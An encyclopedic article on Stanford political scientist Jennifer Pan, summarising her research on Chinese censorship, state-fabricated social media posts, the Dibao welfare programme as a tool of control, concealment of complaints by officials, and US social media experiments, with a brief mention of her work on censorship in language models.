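# Jennifer Pan: her work on Chinese censorship, propaganda and political communication, and how it led to AI

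## Education, career and research methods

Jennifer Pan is a political scientist at Stanford University who studies how authoritarian governments, especially China's, control information and manage discontent. Such governments rarely say what they censor or which social media posts their own employees write, so outsiders long relied on leaked instructions and anecdote. Pan measures these activities using experiments and large collections of online posts. With the political scientists Gary King and Margaret Roberts, she studied what Chinese censors delete and what the state posts. Her book *Welfare for Autocrats* (2020) is about social assistance as a tool of political control. Since 2025 she has also published on political bias and censorship in large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text to produce text, such as those behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek. When a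 chatbot returns no answer to a political question, the user can't easily tell whether somebody removed something or why, much like the reader of a Chinese website from which a post has disappeared.

### From consulting to political science

Pan graduated summa cum laude from Princeton University's School of Public and International Affairs in 2004, according to her Stanford University faculty profile, *Jennifer Pan*. She was a consultant at McKinsey & Company in New York and Beijing until 2009. She also worked for the Clinton Foundation's HIV/AIDS Initiative and China's Center for Disease Control, according to her profile at Stanford's Center on Philanthropy and Civil Society, also titled *Jennifer Pan*.

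Pan's first publications are about HIV treatment. She lists two articles from 2005 and a book chapter from 2006, all with Zhang Fujie as first author, on China's programme of free antiretroviral drugs, which keep HIV in check. The chapter covers the programme's start in rural China. The government introduced the programme in 2003. Mortality fell from 39.3 deaths per 100 person-years in 2002 to 3.1 in 2014, according to *Optimizing Treatment for Adults with HIV/AIDS in China* (Cao, Hsieh and Li, 2020). A person-year is one patient followed for one year.

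Pan then left the private sector for a doctorate at Harvard. She told SCCEI, Stanford's center for research on the Chinese economy, in its *Meet our Researchers* interview that she wanted to find out whether she could "learn something about the world and have confidence in that knowledge". She was interested in China because she had lived and worked there, but she was more interested in research methods. At Harvard she was a teaching fellow for King's course on advanced quantitative methods and taught mathematics to incoming doctoral students.

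Pan began studying censorship by accident. She, King and Roberts were developing ways to analyse Chinese text by computer, and they collected many social media posts simply because they needed Chinese text. When they later returned to the source sites, they found that censors had removed some of the posts they had saved. Pan told SCCEI that several joint papers followed, and then a research agenda on political communication in non-democratic countries.

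Pan received her PhD from Harvard's Department of Government in 2015 and joined Stanford's Department of Communication as an assistant professor. By then she had won the 2014 Kellogg/Notre Dame Award, the Midwest Political Science Association's award for the best paper in comparative politics. In 2019–2020 she held a fellowship at the Center for Advanced Study in the Behavioral Sciences, which is also at Stanford. According to Stanford University's *Report of the president*, she became an associate professor on September 1, 2021. She became a full professor on September 1, 2022, according to the university's *Report of the president* (2022). She became a Senior Fellow at the Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies at the same time, as the institute announced in *Jennifer Pan to Become FSI's Newest Senior Fellow*.

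Today Pan is the Sir Robert Ho Tung Professor of Chinese Studies and Professor of Communication. She still holds the senior fellowship. Her main post is in Communication, but she is also a professor by courtesy in Political Science and Sociology. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence lists her as a faculty affiliate.

### Delegated enforcement and the traces it leaves

The way China organises censorship, the selective exclusion of information, allowed Pan and her co-authors to keep copies of deleted posts. Companies carry out most of the censorship under a system of delegated enforcement, in which the state requires them to remove content and punishes those that fail to.

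A Chinese social media company needs official permission to operate and answers to the authorities for what its users publish. The authorities set general rules about forbidden content and send instructions about particular events. The company pays for filtering software and for staff to read posts, and it decides which posts to allow. If forbidden material stays up, the company risks a fine, suspension or closure. Some filters block posts before anyone else sees them, but much of the censorship happens after publication, and staff need time to read and delete posts. Anyone who downloads posts during that time can check later which ones are missing.

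The same arrangement makes the results harder to interpret, because company staff do the deleting and have to guess what officials want. Fear of a fine pushes them to remove too much, while wanting to keep users on a lively site pushes them to remove too little. Patterns in the deletions therefore reflect the government's wishes only to the extent that companies know and follow them. A government also has far more leverage over a firm with offices and staff in the country than over a foreign one, whose service it can often do little about except block. Pan examined this difference in a 2017 article on how the market position of domestic and foreign firms shapes internet censorship strategies.

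In much of her work on China, Pan infers a government's aims from the marks its controls leave in large datasets. The researcher collects material before the control acts on it, goes back to record what has changed, and sorts the missing and surviving items by subject and attitude. The two groups must then be compared. Suppose that 60% of the deleted posts on a topic criticise the government, and so do 60% of the surviving ones. Criticism then made no difference to what the censors removed, although the deleted posts alone would suggest a rule against it.

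Inferring the aim behind a censorship rule is harder than identifying the rule. Officials might order the same deletions because they fear a riot or because they fear embarrassment in front of their superiors. Archives of deleted posts also omit anything people were too afraid to write. Pan's inferences are therefore firmest about what censors do with material that people have already written.

### Automated text analysis

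No team can read millions of posts, so Pan and her colleagues read a sample and use software to classify the rest. People first define categories, such as complaints about an official or praise for one, and label the sample by hand. The software turns each post into numbers, in the simplest version a count of each word, and learns which words tend to go with which label. It then uses those patterns to label the unread posts. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so the software must first split the text into words.

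Such software makes mistakes, and for many political questions the mistakes matter less than one would think. Take a million posts, of which 5 per cent are complaints. Let the software recognise 80 per cent of the complaints and wrongly flag 10 per cent of everything else. It will flag 40,000 real complaints and 95,000 other posts, 13.5 per cent of the total, which is badly wrong. But if the hand-labelled sample has revealed the two error rates, the true share p follows from

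0.135 = 0.8p + 0.1(1 − p),

which gives p = 0.05. The researcher still cannot say with confidence whether any one post is a complaint, yet knows how common complaints are, and the share is usually what a political scientist wants. The correction fails if the error rates in the sample do not hold for the rest. That is a real danger on Chinese social media, where users keep inventing new slang to get past filters.

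Later projects use deep learning, in which software with many layers of adjustable numbers learns to find useful patterns, but people still check the output. In one project that Pan described to SCCEI, she, Yingdan Lu and three co-authors studied how much information enters China despite censorship. They built a system that matched content across languages on Twitter and Sina Weibo, a Chinese microblogging service, as Covid-19 spread around the world. Human annotators worked alongside the system, and the team then examined the matches in depth to identify those in which information had flowed into China. About a quarter of the content that was relevant to China and drew wide attention on Twitter reached Weibo. This figure does not estimate how much foreign information gets through overall. State-controlled and commercial Chinese media brought in most of the content, and ordinary Weibo users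 with no tie to the media or the government brought in some too.

### Why experiments show cause

Text analysis alone can show that one kind of post disappears more often than another, but not why. Posts about a protest, for example, may also come from accounts with more followers or include more photographs, and censors may be reacting to those features instead.

The trouble is general, and a little notation helps. Let Y₁ be how a person would turn out with some treatment and Y₀ how the same person would turn out without it. The effect on that person is Y₁ − Y₀, but nobody ever sees both. What a researcher sees is the average among people who had the treatment and the average among people who did not, and the gap between them has two parts:

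observed gap = average effect on the treated + (average Y₀ of the treated − average Y₀ of the untreated).

The part in brackets is the difference that would exist between the two groups even without the treatment. It could be large if heavy Facebook users were more partisan to begin with, and a bigger dataset would not shrink it. When a lottery decides who gets the treatment, the two groups are alike on average in everything, including things the researcher never thought to measure. The part in brackets then averages out to zero, apart from chance differences that become smaller as the groups grow. Researchers studying censorship cannot assign a government's policy by lottery, but they can randomise what the censors receive.

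Pan was part of a large team that studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, and its papers contain both kinds of evidence. In an observational paper, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2023) analysed aggregated data on 208 million US Facebook users. Liberals and conservatives saw rather different political news. The gap was wider in what the feed displayed than in what users could have seen, and wider still in what they clicked on or reacted to. These data do not establish whether the ranking algorithm drives Americans apart, because people also choose their friends and the pages they follow.

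Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment to test the effect of the algorithm itself in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* They assigned some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, while the others kept the platform's usual ranking. Users with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. On both, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Over three months, the change did not significantly alter polarisation on issues, dislike of the other party, political knowledge or the other main attitudes the team measured.

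### Work outside China

Other experiments in the 2020 project had similar results. A second paper in *Science* reported on users whose feeds contained no reshared posts for three months. They saw far less political news and knew less about the news, but their political attitudes did not measurably change. In *Nature*, Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) cut what 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, with no measurable effect on eight measures of attitude chosen in advance. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) reported the most drastic treatment, in which a random subset of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users deactivated their accounts for the six weeks before the vote. Deactivation reduced political participation, mainly online. Its effects on polarisation and turnout were close to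 zero, and the estimates were precise enough to be evidence that any effect of six weeks away was small. These results do not show that social media has no influence on politics. The treatments lasted weeks or months in a single campaign, and everyone outside the experiments kept using the platforms as before. If ranking algorithms change what politicians and newspapers publish, that would affect both groups, and comparing them would miss it. Pan told SCCEI that social media is neither "liberation technology" nor the cause of all of society's problems.

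Her other work on the United States includes an experiment with Ruth Appel and Roberts (2023), in which they showed people false headlines. Republicans who agreed a headline was false were still half as likely as Democrats to want it removed, and more than twice as likely to regard removal as censorship. Agreement on the facts would therefore not end disagreement over what platforms should remove. Pan has also studied authoritarian rule outside China. In *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020), she and Alexandra Siegel argued that repression in Saudi Arabia did not stop people from criticising the government online.

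## What Chinese censors delete and what the state posts

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) tested two explanations of what Chinese censors delete. The first, which many writers on the Chinese internet used to assume, is that censors remove criticism of the government. The second is that they remove posts with collective action potential, meaning posts tied to people gathering or organising outside the state's control, whether or not the posts criticise the government. The two explanations are hard to tell apart at an actual protest, because protesters usually have complaints. But only the first predicts that censors will delete an angry post about a mayor whom nobody is protesting against, and only the second predicts that they will delete a post that mentions a riot in order to praise the police.

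### Posts that disappeared in 2011

The team's software saved posts from 1,382 Chinese websites, mainly blogs and discussion forums, during the first half of 2011. It had to save them quickly because censors did most of their deleting within 24 hours. Removed pages often carried a notice, sometimes with cartoon police officers, so the team could tell a deletion from a broken link.

The team collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online game, and drew about 127,000 at random for closer analysis. Censors had deleted about 13% of posts overall. The team had rated each topic's sensitivity in advance, but these ratings only weakly predicted deletion. Censors deleted 24% of posts on the topics rated most sensitive and 16% on those rated least sensitive.

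What was happening at the time mattered more. Online discussion comes in bursts, and the team found 87 in which the daily number of posts on a topic rose far above normal, roughly by more than three standard deviations. They identified the event behind each burst and sorted the events into five classes: collective action potential, criticism of the censors, pornography, government policy and other news. An event went into the first class if it involved a protest or a crowd offline, concerned people who had organised one before, or stirred nationalist feeling of a kind that had led to protest before. Two people who applied the rules independently agreed on 86 of the 87 events. For each burst the team calculated

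censorship magnitude = % deleted during the burst − % deleted at other times.

The average was 27 percentage points for events with collective action potential, −1 for policy and −4 for other news. Censors always deleted pornography and criticism of themselves at a high rate. One of the most heavily censored events, a rush to buy salt in Zhejiang province, had no connection with the government. A false rumour that iodised salt protects against radiation set off the rush after the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan.

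The next step was to compare posts for and against the government within the same event. Bayes' rule converts the estimated shares of critical posts into a deletion rate:

P(deleted | critical) = P(critical | deleted) × P(deleted) ÷ P(critical).

The team looked at three events with collective action potential: Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia, and bombings in Fuzhou by a man angry about housing demolition. Censors deleted about 80% of the posts on these events, whether the posts criticised the state or supported it. They deleted about 10% of both critical and supportive posts on the one-child policy, corruption policy and rising food prices.

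For example, one blogger attacked the city government of Yulin, in Shaanxi province, by name, writing that its officials all had mistresses and that it was "shameless with greed". Censors left that post up, but they quickly removed one in which another blogger condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government for raising compensation for demolished homes faster than inflation. Censors who were protecting the government's image would have removed the first post and kept the second.

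The classification is open to question. Ai Weiwei's arrest counts as an event with collective action potential because Ai had organised people before, although an arrest is not a protest. A rule against discussing prominent dissidents would lead to the same deletions, including deletions of posts that supported the government.

In *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019) pointed out that many of the sampled posts coincided with state campaigns asking the public to comment on policy proposals. Censors have little reason to delete complaints that officials have requested, and their tolerance of those complaints may not extend to others. After reanalysing the study's aggregate data and examining censorship directives, they concluded that the evidence supports only a more conservative version of the thesis. Their objection weakens the claim that censors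 tolerate criticism, but it does not explain why censors deleted praise for the government's handling of a bombing.

### Randomised posts and a website of their own

Many sites hold back some posts before anyone can see them, so collecting published posts misses these. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China*, King, Pan and Roberts (2014) therefore submitted posts themselves. They opened two accounts on each of 100 social media sites, including the three largest Twitter-like services. Between April and July 2013, they submitted 1,200 posts about current events.

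Native speakers wrote every post by hand, using real posts as models. The same people wrote the posts for and against the government, using the same keywords in both versions and keeping each to 100–200 characters. Each account submitted one post about a protest and one about a policy, and was randomly assigned which would support the government and which would criticise it.

Writing about an event with collective action potential raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. There were four such events: a self-immolation over Tibet, a village protest about farmland taken for a golf course, an album by Ai Weiwei about his imprisonment, and a deadly clash in Xinjiang. Across these and eight other events, whether a post supported the government made no consistent difference to its chance of being censored. The eight included scandals on which officials probably had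 not invited comment, such as the investigation of a vice governor of Sichuan. This partly answers Gueorguiev and Malesky, though the evidence comes from only a handful of events.

The experiment also showed that the automatic filters worked badly. Two-thirds of the sites held at least some posts for review. They held 40% of the team's submissions, and 63% of those never appeared. Yet the filters were, if anything, slightly more likely to stop posts that favoured the government. For instance, posts praising a new anti-corruption policy used the word "corruption" more often than posts attacking it. Human censors later corrected these errors, and the filters accounted for almost none of the extra censorship of protest-related posts.

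To learn how companies do this work, the team set up their own social media site inside China. They bought a web address, rented server space, installed popular forum software and asked the supplier's support staff how to satisfy the government. They kept the site closed to the public to avoid interfering with real discussion. The support staff were paid to answer such questions, so the team could learn from them without interviewing censors in secret, which is risky for everyone involved.

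The software came with automatic review switched off. The site's owner could choose to hold posts by keyword, by the user's internet address or posting history, or by time of day. The staff advised hiring two or three censors for every 50,000 users, which implies 50,000 to 75,000 censors at companies across China. Because the government leaves enforcement to companies, they choose their own tools, which explains why researchers studying different sites kept finding different lists of banned words.

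Government-run sites held posts for review more often than private sites did. The authors say this is because the government can fire its own employees for missing a dangerous post, but usually can't fire a private company's.

### Criticism of Xi Jinping and criticism under him

The 2011 posts date from before Xi Jinping took power, and the experiment took place in his first year as president. King and colleagues did one test on criticism of Xi personally. In December 2013 Xi queued and paid for steamed buns at an ordinary Beijing restaurant, and people online used the visit to discuss corruption, house prices and the absence of elections. The team collected 82,280 posts. Censors deleted 18% of those critical of Xi and 14% of the supportive ones, with 95% confidence intervals of 13 to 22% and 8 to 22%. These results show no clear difference, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate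 one. Because the team collected the posts after publication, the test also missed any that filters had already stopped, which the experiment was designed to detect.

Other evidence suggests that some criticism does attract censorship. Li Shao's *Dilemma of Criticism* (2018) found that criticism of one-party rule raises the likelihood of censorship in the Chinese media, in addition to any effect of collective action potential. Criticising one-party rule is different from calling the officials of Yulin greedy. During the Communist Party's 2017 congress, the messaging service WeChat blocked messages that criticised the event and its leaders, but also neutral and even potentially favourable references to official policy. Protecting leaders from criticism would not require blocking neutral or favourable messages. The narrow definition of collective action does not explain the blocking well either,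 since most of the discussion was not about protest.

China's official rules are broader than the 2013 finding suggests. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, told a US congressional commission that the rules forbid content "damaging the reputation or interests of the state". But the 2013 study measured actual deletions, and a written ban is not evidence of how often companies apply it.

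In *Beijing's economic censorship, prominent Uyghur scholar jailed* (2024), the American watchdog Freedom House described an increasingly harsh crackdown on pessimistic commentary about the economy. The most extreme example it gave was the reported disappearance of Zhu Hengpeng, a well-known economist at a state think tank, after Zhu made disparaging remarks. In 2011, censors tolerated complaints about subjects like economic policy.

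None of this later evidence repeats the original comparison between critical and supportive posts on the same event. The finding that has held up best is that censors target talk of protest whether the writer supports or opposes the government. The stronger claim, that criticism makes no difference to whether a post is censored, fits complaints about policies and local officials from 2011 to 2013. It doesn't reliably predict what happens now to people who attack Xi, the Party's right to rule or its management of the economy.

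### The 50 Cent Party

The Chinese state also adds posts of its own. People in China call the writers the 50 Cent Party, after a rumour that they earn half a yuan for each post they write while posing as an ordinary user. Most journalists and scholars, at first including King, Pan and Roberts, believed that these writers argued with the government's critics.

In December 2014 a blogger called Xiaolan released two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi province. He told Quartz that he had hacked the office's account (*Hacked emails reveal China's elaborate and absurd internet propaganda machine*). For *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (2017), King, Pan and Roberts extracted 43,757 posts from the emails. Workers had sent in many of these to prove that they had done their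 assignments. 99.3% of the posts came from more than 200 government offices, including the tax bureau and the district court. The team found no sign that workers were paid per post.

The team read 200 randomly chosen posts and found none that argued with critics or taunted foreign countries. They estimated that about 80% of posts in the whole archive were cheerleading, such as patriotic slogans, encouragement and tributes to revolutionary martyrs. Another 14% praised particular policies or made friendly suggestions. Chinese internet users saw the 50 Cent Party quite differently. Of 128 posts by people whom other users had accused of belonging to it, 65% contained arguments or taunts.

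Because workers might have reported only their blandest posts, the team downloaded everything it could from the 498 Weibo accounts identified in the emails. Cheerleading fell to 51% of these posts, but argument still made up only 6%.

To find such accounts outside Zhanggong without leaked emails, they searched for accounts that had commented on or forwarded a county government's Weibo posts and had no more than ten followers. In 100 randomly chosen counties, 64% of the posts from these accounts were cheerleading and about 8% were argument or taunts.

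The team then checked the method by writing to the owners. Posing as ordinary users, they complimented the owners on their comments and asked whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for this work. Of the suspected government writers who replied, 59% said yes. So did 57% of the known ones from the leak and 19% of a comparison group of ordinary users. If q is the share of suspects who really did such work, and they were as candid as the known writers, then

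0.59 = 0.57q + 0.19(1 − q).

This gives a q of about 1.05. A share cannot exceed 1, but random error could easily push the estimate that high if nearly all the suspects were government writers. Only 6.5% of the people contacted replied, and the authors withheld the sample size to protect them, so nobody else can calculate the margin of error. The search rule could also miss other kinds of government writer. The authors acknowledged that the police and the Communist Youth League might run their own operations, with different content.

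### Where 448 million comes from

The study's best-known number is its estimate that the government fabricates 448 million posts a year. Newspapers first reported a higher figure. The Los Angeles Times' *Who needs censorship?* (2016) gave 488 million, from an early draft. The published calculation starts with the 30,215 leaked posts from a single year. The team had found 1,031 accounts in Zhanggong that seemed to exist only for this work, and 202 of them were in the archive. They assumed the archive held the same fraction of the district's posts as of its accounts, and scaled up from there.

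| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Posts in Zhanggong in a year | 30,215 × 1,031 ÷ 202 | 154,216 |
| Posts per internet user in Zhanggong | 154,216 ÷ (468,461 × 0.62) | 0.531 |
| Posts in Jiangxi | 0.531 × (0.62 × 22.1 million + 0.275 × 23.1 million) | 10.65 million |
| Posts per internet user in Jiangxi | 10.65 million ÷ 14.68 million | 0.7255 |
| Posts in China | 0.7255 × 617.58 million | 448 million |

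The calculation uses two different counts of internet users in Jiangxi. The third step applies national rates of internet use to the province's urban and rural residents, which implies about 20.1 million users, but the fourth step divides by 14.68 million. Using 20.1 million in both steps lowers the national total to about 328 million. The published figure would still be right if internet use in Zhanggong was also about 27% lower than the national urban rate, but the second step assumes that it was not.

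By the study's estimates, the government fabricates about one in every 380 posts on commercial sites, not one in 178 as the study states. About 212 million of the fabricated posts are on those sites, among some 80 billion others. The study's ratio comes from dividing 80 billion by all 448 million fabricated posts, including those on other sites.

A larger uncertainty is that Pan and her co-authors measured the volume of posts in only one district, although they checked the content in 100 counties. That district was an early Communist base, and its officials may take propaganda unusually seriously. "Hundreds of millions" is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but the estimate is not precise to three digits.

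### Distraction or routine work

King and colleagues argued that the cheerleading is meant to distract people from protests and grievances. Changing the subject may end an argument that answering critics would prolong. The posts came in coordinated bursts, which offers some support for this view. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, the Zhanggong office circulated an email at 5.30 pm that highlighted popular posts about the violence. By 8 pm it was reporting hundreds of new posts on subjects such as local economic development and the "China Dream", Xi's slogan for national revival.

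The largest burst is weaker evidence that the posts were meant to distract. More than 18,000 posts about martyrs appeared around Qingming, the spring festival on which Chinese families honour their dead. Pan and her co-authors note that the festival has a history of protest, but posts about martyrs would be expected then anyway. About half of the estimated national total went to government websites, which people tempted to riot seem unlikely to read. Officials may have been meeting a quota with whatever was easiest to write. Pan and her co-authors accepted that the posts might be an extension of ordinary propaganda work, and they did not measure whether anyone was distracted. The evidence that officials posted cheerleading is much stronger than the evidence of why they did it.

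*Global Times*, a newspaper published by the Party's *People's Daily*, responded to the early draft with an editorial in Chinese only. The newspaper defended public opinion guidance as generally accepted in Chinese society, and said that social media had left the government "no choice" but to adopt stronger methods. King and colleagues read this as tacit confirmation of their findings and of the leaked archive, because the editorial summarised the results without disputing them, though it did suggest that they had confused government writers with unauthorised volunteers.

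The editorial is good evidence that a Party newspaper felt able to defend the practice in public. It is weak confirmation of the results, since its writers may have known nothing about Zhanggong and were working from a draft that still had the figure of 488 million.

The team also tested the claim that the public accepts public opinion guidance. Among comments on the newspaper's site that expressed a view, 82% supported it. On Weibo, only 30% did, and 63% were critical.

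### Wikipedia and Douyin

Blocking a website, unlike deleting a single post, removes everything on it, including pages that no censor has read. China blocked all of Chinese-language Wikipedia in May 2015. In *Censorship's Effect on Incidental Exposure to Information* (2020), Pan and Roberts used the block to compare pages that readers had looked for with pages they had come across by chance. Readers in mainland China had been much more likely to reach Wikipedia's material on politics and history by chance than by looking for it. People who know what they want can sometimes get around a block, but they won't look for pages they have never heard of. The study did not test whether the lost pages would have changed readers' views.

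State propaganda has also moved to video, often under official names. For *Decentralized Propaganda in the Era of Digital Media* (2025), Lu, Pan, Xu Xu and Yiqing Xu collected more than five million videos from over 18,000 accounts tied to the Chinese state on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Newspaper and television propaganda flowed mainly from the centre down. The team found that on Douyin, officials at many levels make their own videos, and material travels between them in several directions. This gives the state thousands of chances to find something people will watch. The number of videos measures how much the state produces but not how many viewers it persuades.

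## Welfare for Autocrats and how officials manage discontent

Deleting a post doesn't resolve the grievance behind it, but local officials in China can also try to use benefits to keep people who might cause trouble quiet. *Welfare for Autocrats* explains how they came to use a programme for the poor in this way. Pan had already worked on the idea in her doctoral dissertation, *Buying Inertia* (2015), where she argued that authoritarian governments use selective welfare to prevent disorder when they can find out what individuals privately want.

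### Who should receive Dibao

The programme is Dibao, China's minimum livelihood guarantee, which pays cash to households whose income falls below a line set by the local government. Income officially decides who qualifies, but Chen, Pan and Xu explain in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016) that a household has to apply through its residential committee, the lowest level of urban administration, and that some localities have tried to limit the benefit to people who can't find work.

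A 2012 study by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, cited by the South China Morning Post, found that only 20 to 30% of entitled households received the benefit. With coverage this low, the people who distribute it have a lot of choice over who gets it.

### Seepage and repressive assistance

The designers of Dibao thought that relieving the worst urban poverty would help keep cities calm. That aim gave officials no reason to favor one destitute household over another. In 1999, demonstrations by followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, alarmed the Communist Party about how far opposition might have spread. Concern with social control then began to shape policies that had little to do with it. Pan calls this "seepage", which occurs when "a goal or priority of the regime impacts an unrelated policy".

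Seepage in Dibao occurred largely through the way local officials ran the programme. They began to steer the benefit towards "targeted populations", the residents whom the authorities regard as potential troublemakers. Pan calls this "repressive assistance", aid that the state uses to control people before they cause any disturbance. Her chapter *Repressing with Social Assistance* explains that paying someone a benefit gives officials a reason to keep visiting, and that the visits also serve as surveillance. The recipient comes to depend on the money and to feel obliged to the people who provide it.

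The publisher's summary, which the USC US-China Institute carries, presents the book as a challenge to the usual scholarly view that concessions and repression are alternatives. Pan rejects the more charitable reading that officials are helping former offenders stay out of trouble, as governments elsewhere do. According to *Buying time*, a review in China Books Review, she objects that this reading accepts the Chinese government's idea of crime, which includes personal grievances, political dissent, religious practice and collective action.

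### Need or threat

According to a review of the book by the political scientist Samantha Vortherms (2022) in *The China Journal*, Pan interviewed more than 100 officials and Dibao recipients in four provinces, surveyed 100 neighbourhoods in four cities, and analysed more than a decade of policy documents and media reports. She also used a nationally representative sample of urban residents and an experiment on county governments. Pan found that members of targeted populations were more likely to receive Dibao than equally poor people outside these groups.

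The comparison has to be between equally poor people, because need could otherwise explain the pattern. Someone just out of prison often has no job and no savings, and would qualify under any fair system. Comparing people with similar incomes deals with much of this problem, but officials may know about debts, illness or a family breakdown that a survey misses. The interviews help because they record how officials and recipients describe the programme.

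Vortherms praised the book most for showing how social control works at ground level, where officials do most of it and few scholars have studied it. Her main objection is that Pan does not set out the conditions under which seepage occurs, and mentions education and environmental management only briefly as other possible cases. A reader could conclude that social control has seeped into every Chinese policy, which would make the concept too loose to be useful for prediction. The objection matters less for the account of Dibao, which rests on evidence about that programme. But the neighbourhood survey covers only four cities and the national sample only urban residents, while Dibao also operates in the countryside.

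### Whether it buys calm

Pan found little sign that repressive assistance reduces protest and similar activity on average among the people it targets, although it deters some specific activities. China Books Review reports that people in areas that used Dibao for security were as likely to take part in collective action as people elsewhere. Those areas also had more protests about welfare, and their local governments scored lower on measures of legitimacy.

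Pan's explanation is that the practice creates resentment among poor people who are passed over. A family that has waited years for help sees it go to a neighbour whom officials consider dangerous. That is plausible, but the comparison between areas can't prove it, because officials may have used Dibao for security where people already distrusted them. If so, an average level of protest there might even be a success. The evidence supports little more than the claim in the publisher's summary that the practice "may well backfire".

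Pan's conclusion borrows two measures from computer science to explain why a government might target so many people anyway:

precision = real threats flagged ÷ everyone flagged

recall = real threats flagged ÷ all real threats.

Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of one million would organise a protest. If officials flag 100,000 residents and catch 900 of these organisers, they find 90% of them (recall), but only 0.9% of the people flagged are organisers (precision). The other 99,100 come under suspicion though they would not have organised a protest. Pan argues that officials will choose recall over precision when the system is preoccupied with control and their agencies gain budgets from it. She cites Xinjiang as a place where this seems to have happened.

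### A hint of collective action

The experiment on county governments gets around the problem of need, because every county received a letter from the same fictional family. Chen and colleagues looked for official web forums in all 2,869 Chinese counties and managed to post on 2,103. The writer said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, that his mother was ill and his son at school, and that the residential committee had turned them down for Dibao. He asked for help. One group of counties, chosen at random, received only this letter. The others received it with an extra passage:

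| Added to the letter | Counties | Replied | Replied publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 519 | 32% | 21% |
| Others here have the same problem, and "we'll try to figure out what we can do together" | 525 | 42% | 32% |
| The writer will have to report the problem to higher officials | 531 | 40% | 26% |
| The writer is a long-standing, loyal Party member | 528 | 36% | 25% |

The two threats raised the reply rate by 10 and 8 percentage points, and both increases are statistically significant. The 4-point increase for Party loyalty is not significant, but the margin of error is about 6 points either way, so loyalty may help a little. It did help in counties with active forums. For comparison, the team's 2015 summary of the study cites response rates of about 20% for US state legislators and about 40% for members of Congress on certain issues.

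The hint of collective action was so mild that most people who commented on the design beforehand expected it to have no effect. The hint also made replies more useful. Of all counties assigned the letter with the hint, 18.6% gave direct information about how to qualify, compared with 12.7% of those assigned the plain letter.

Nobody received Dibao as a result, so the experiment measures officials' attention rather than money. The passage about acting together also combines two messages, that other people have the same problem and that they might act on it. Officials may have replied publicly because one answer would serve several families, an explanation the team considered. A version that mentioned the other families without hinting at joint action would have separated the effects of the two messages.

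Chen and colleagues connect the result with the censorship studies. In both, the potential for collective action changes what the authorities do. Censors delete posts about a protest to stop it spreading, and county officials reply to people who hint at one to prevent it. Fewer than 5% of the forums displayed new posts without prior review, so the officials could easily have hidden these hints, but many published them with their replies. They were apparently less worried by a vague remark about acting together than censors are by talk of a protest already under way.

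The experiment also does not show why officials fear protest. They may fear the disruption itself or what their superiors will think of it. Officials responded similarly to the threat of a complaint to their superiors, which gives some support to the second explanation.

### What superiors do not hear

Chinese officials depend on leaders one level above them for promotion, and those leaders rely on reports from below. For *Concealing Corruption* (2018), Pan and Kaiping Chen used leaked emails to see what officials in one prefecture, the level between county and province, left out of their reports. The emails came from the prefecture's propaganda department, which collected online complaints and wrote reports on them. Some reports went to the province and others stayed inside the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare what officials knew with what they passed on.

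Between January and November 2014 the department recorded 1,412 different complaints and sent 590 of them, or 42%, to the province. The proportion depended on whom a complaint accused of wrongdoing such as embezzlement or violence:

| Accused of wrongdoing | Complaints | Sent to the province |
|---|---|---|
| The prefecture | 78 | 17 (22%) |
| Counties where prefecture leaders had been born or had worked | 187 | 71 (38%) |
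| Other counties | 136 | 68 (50%) |

The paper's text gives 31% for the first row, but its counts work out to 22%. Officials passed on accusations against unconnected counties more often than the average complaint, so they were not hiding bad news in general. The result for the prefecture itself remained when Pan and Chen accounted for other explanations, such as how many people a complaint affected or whether the problem was the province's responsibility.

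There is weaker evidence that officials protected counties they had ties to. Pan and Chen report a p-value below 0.01 for the gap between 38% and 50%, meaning that chance would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time if ties made no difference. A standard two-sided test on the counts gives about 0.03. In their fuller analysis, the effect of ties is significant only at the 10% level.

The prefecture could delete posts only on websites it ran, which carried 16% of the complaints. There, it was more likely to censor accusations against itself. Most complaints stayed online elsewhere, and the propaganda department concealed them by leaving them out of its reports. A complaint can therefore remain public without reaching anyone who has the power to act on it, which complicates the explanation that censors tolerate criticism because leaders learn from it how local officials behave. By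 December 2016, Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign had not implicated any of the prefecture-level officials. Some may have been innocent, since the department did not check whether complaints were true.

Emails don't record phone calls or meetings, so provincial officials may have known more than the archive suggests. One prefecture also can't represent the whole country. Pan and Chen found the same pattern of career incentives in 45 of 54 randomly chosen prefectures, which suggests that the motive for concealment is common but doesn't show how often officials act on it. The study is also mainly about officials' careers. Only 4% of the complaints concerned collective action, and officials were not significantly more or less likely to pass those on to their superiors.

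### Charging critics with ordinary crimes

Officials offer benefits and replies to people they hope to placate. Prominent critics are harder to buy off, and arresting them can prompt their supporters to protest. In September 2020 a court sentenced Ren Zhiqiang, a property tycoon and long-standing critic of the Party, to 18 years in prison for corruption. China has many laws against political activity, but Pan, Xu Xu and Yiqing Xu argue in *Disguised Repression* (2026) that a non-political charge damages a critic's moral standing and so makes a public backlash less likely. Such a charge often works better if the critic really did something that the authorities usually overlook, such as evading tax.

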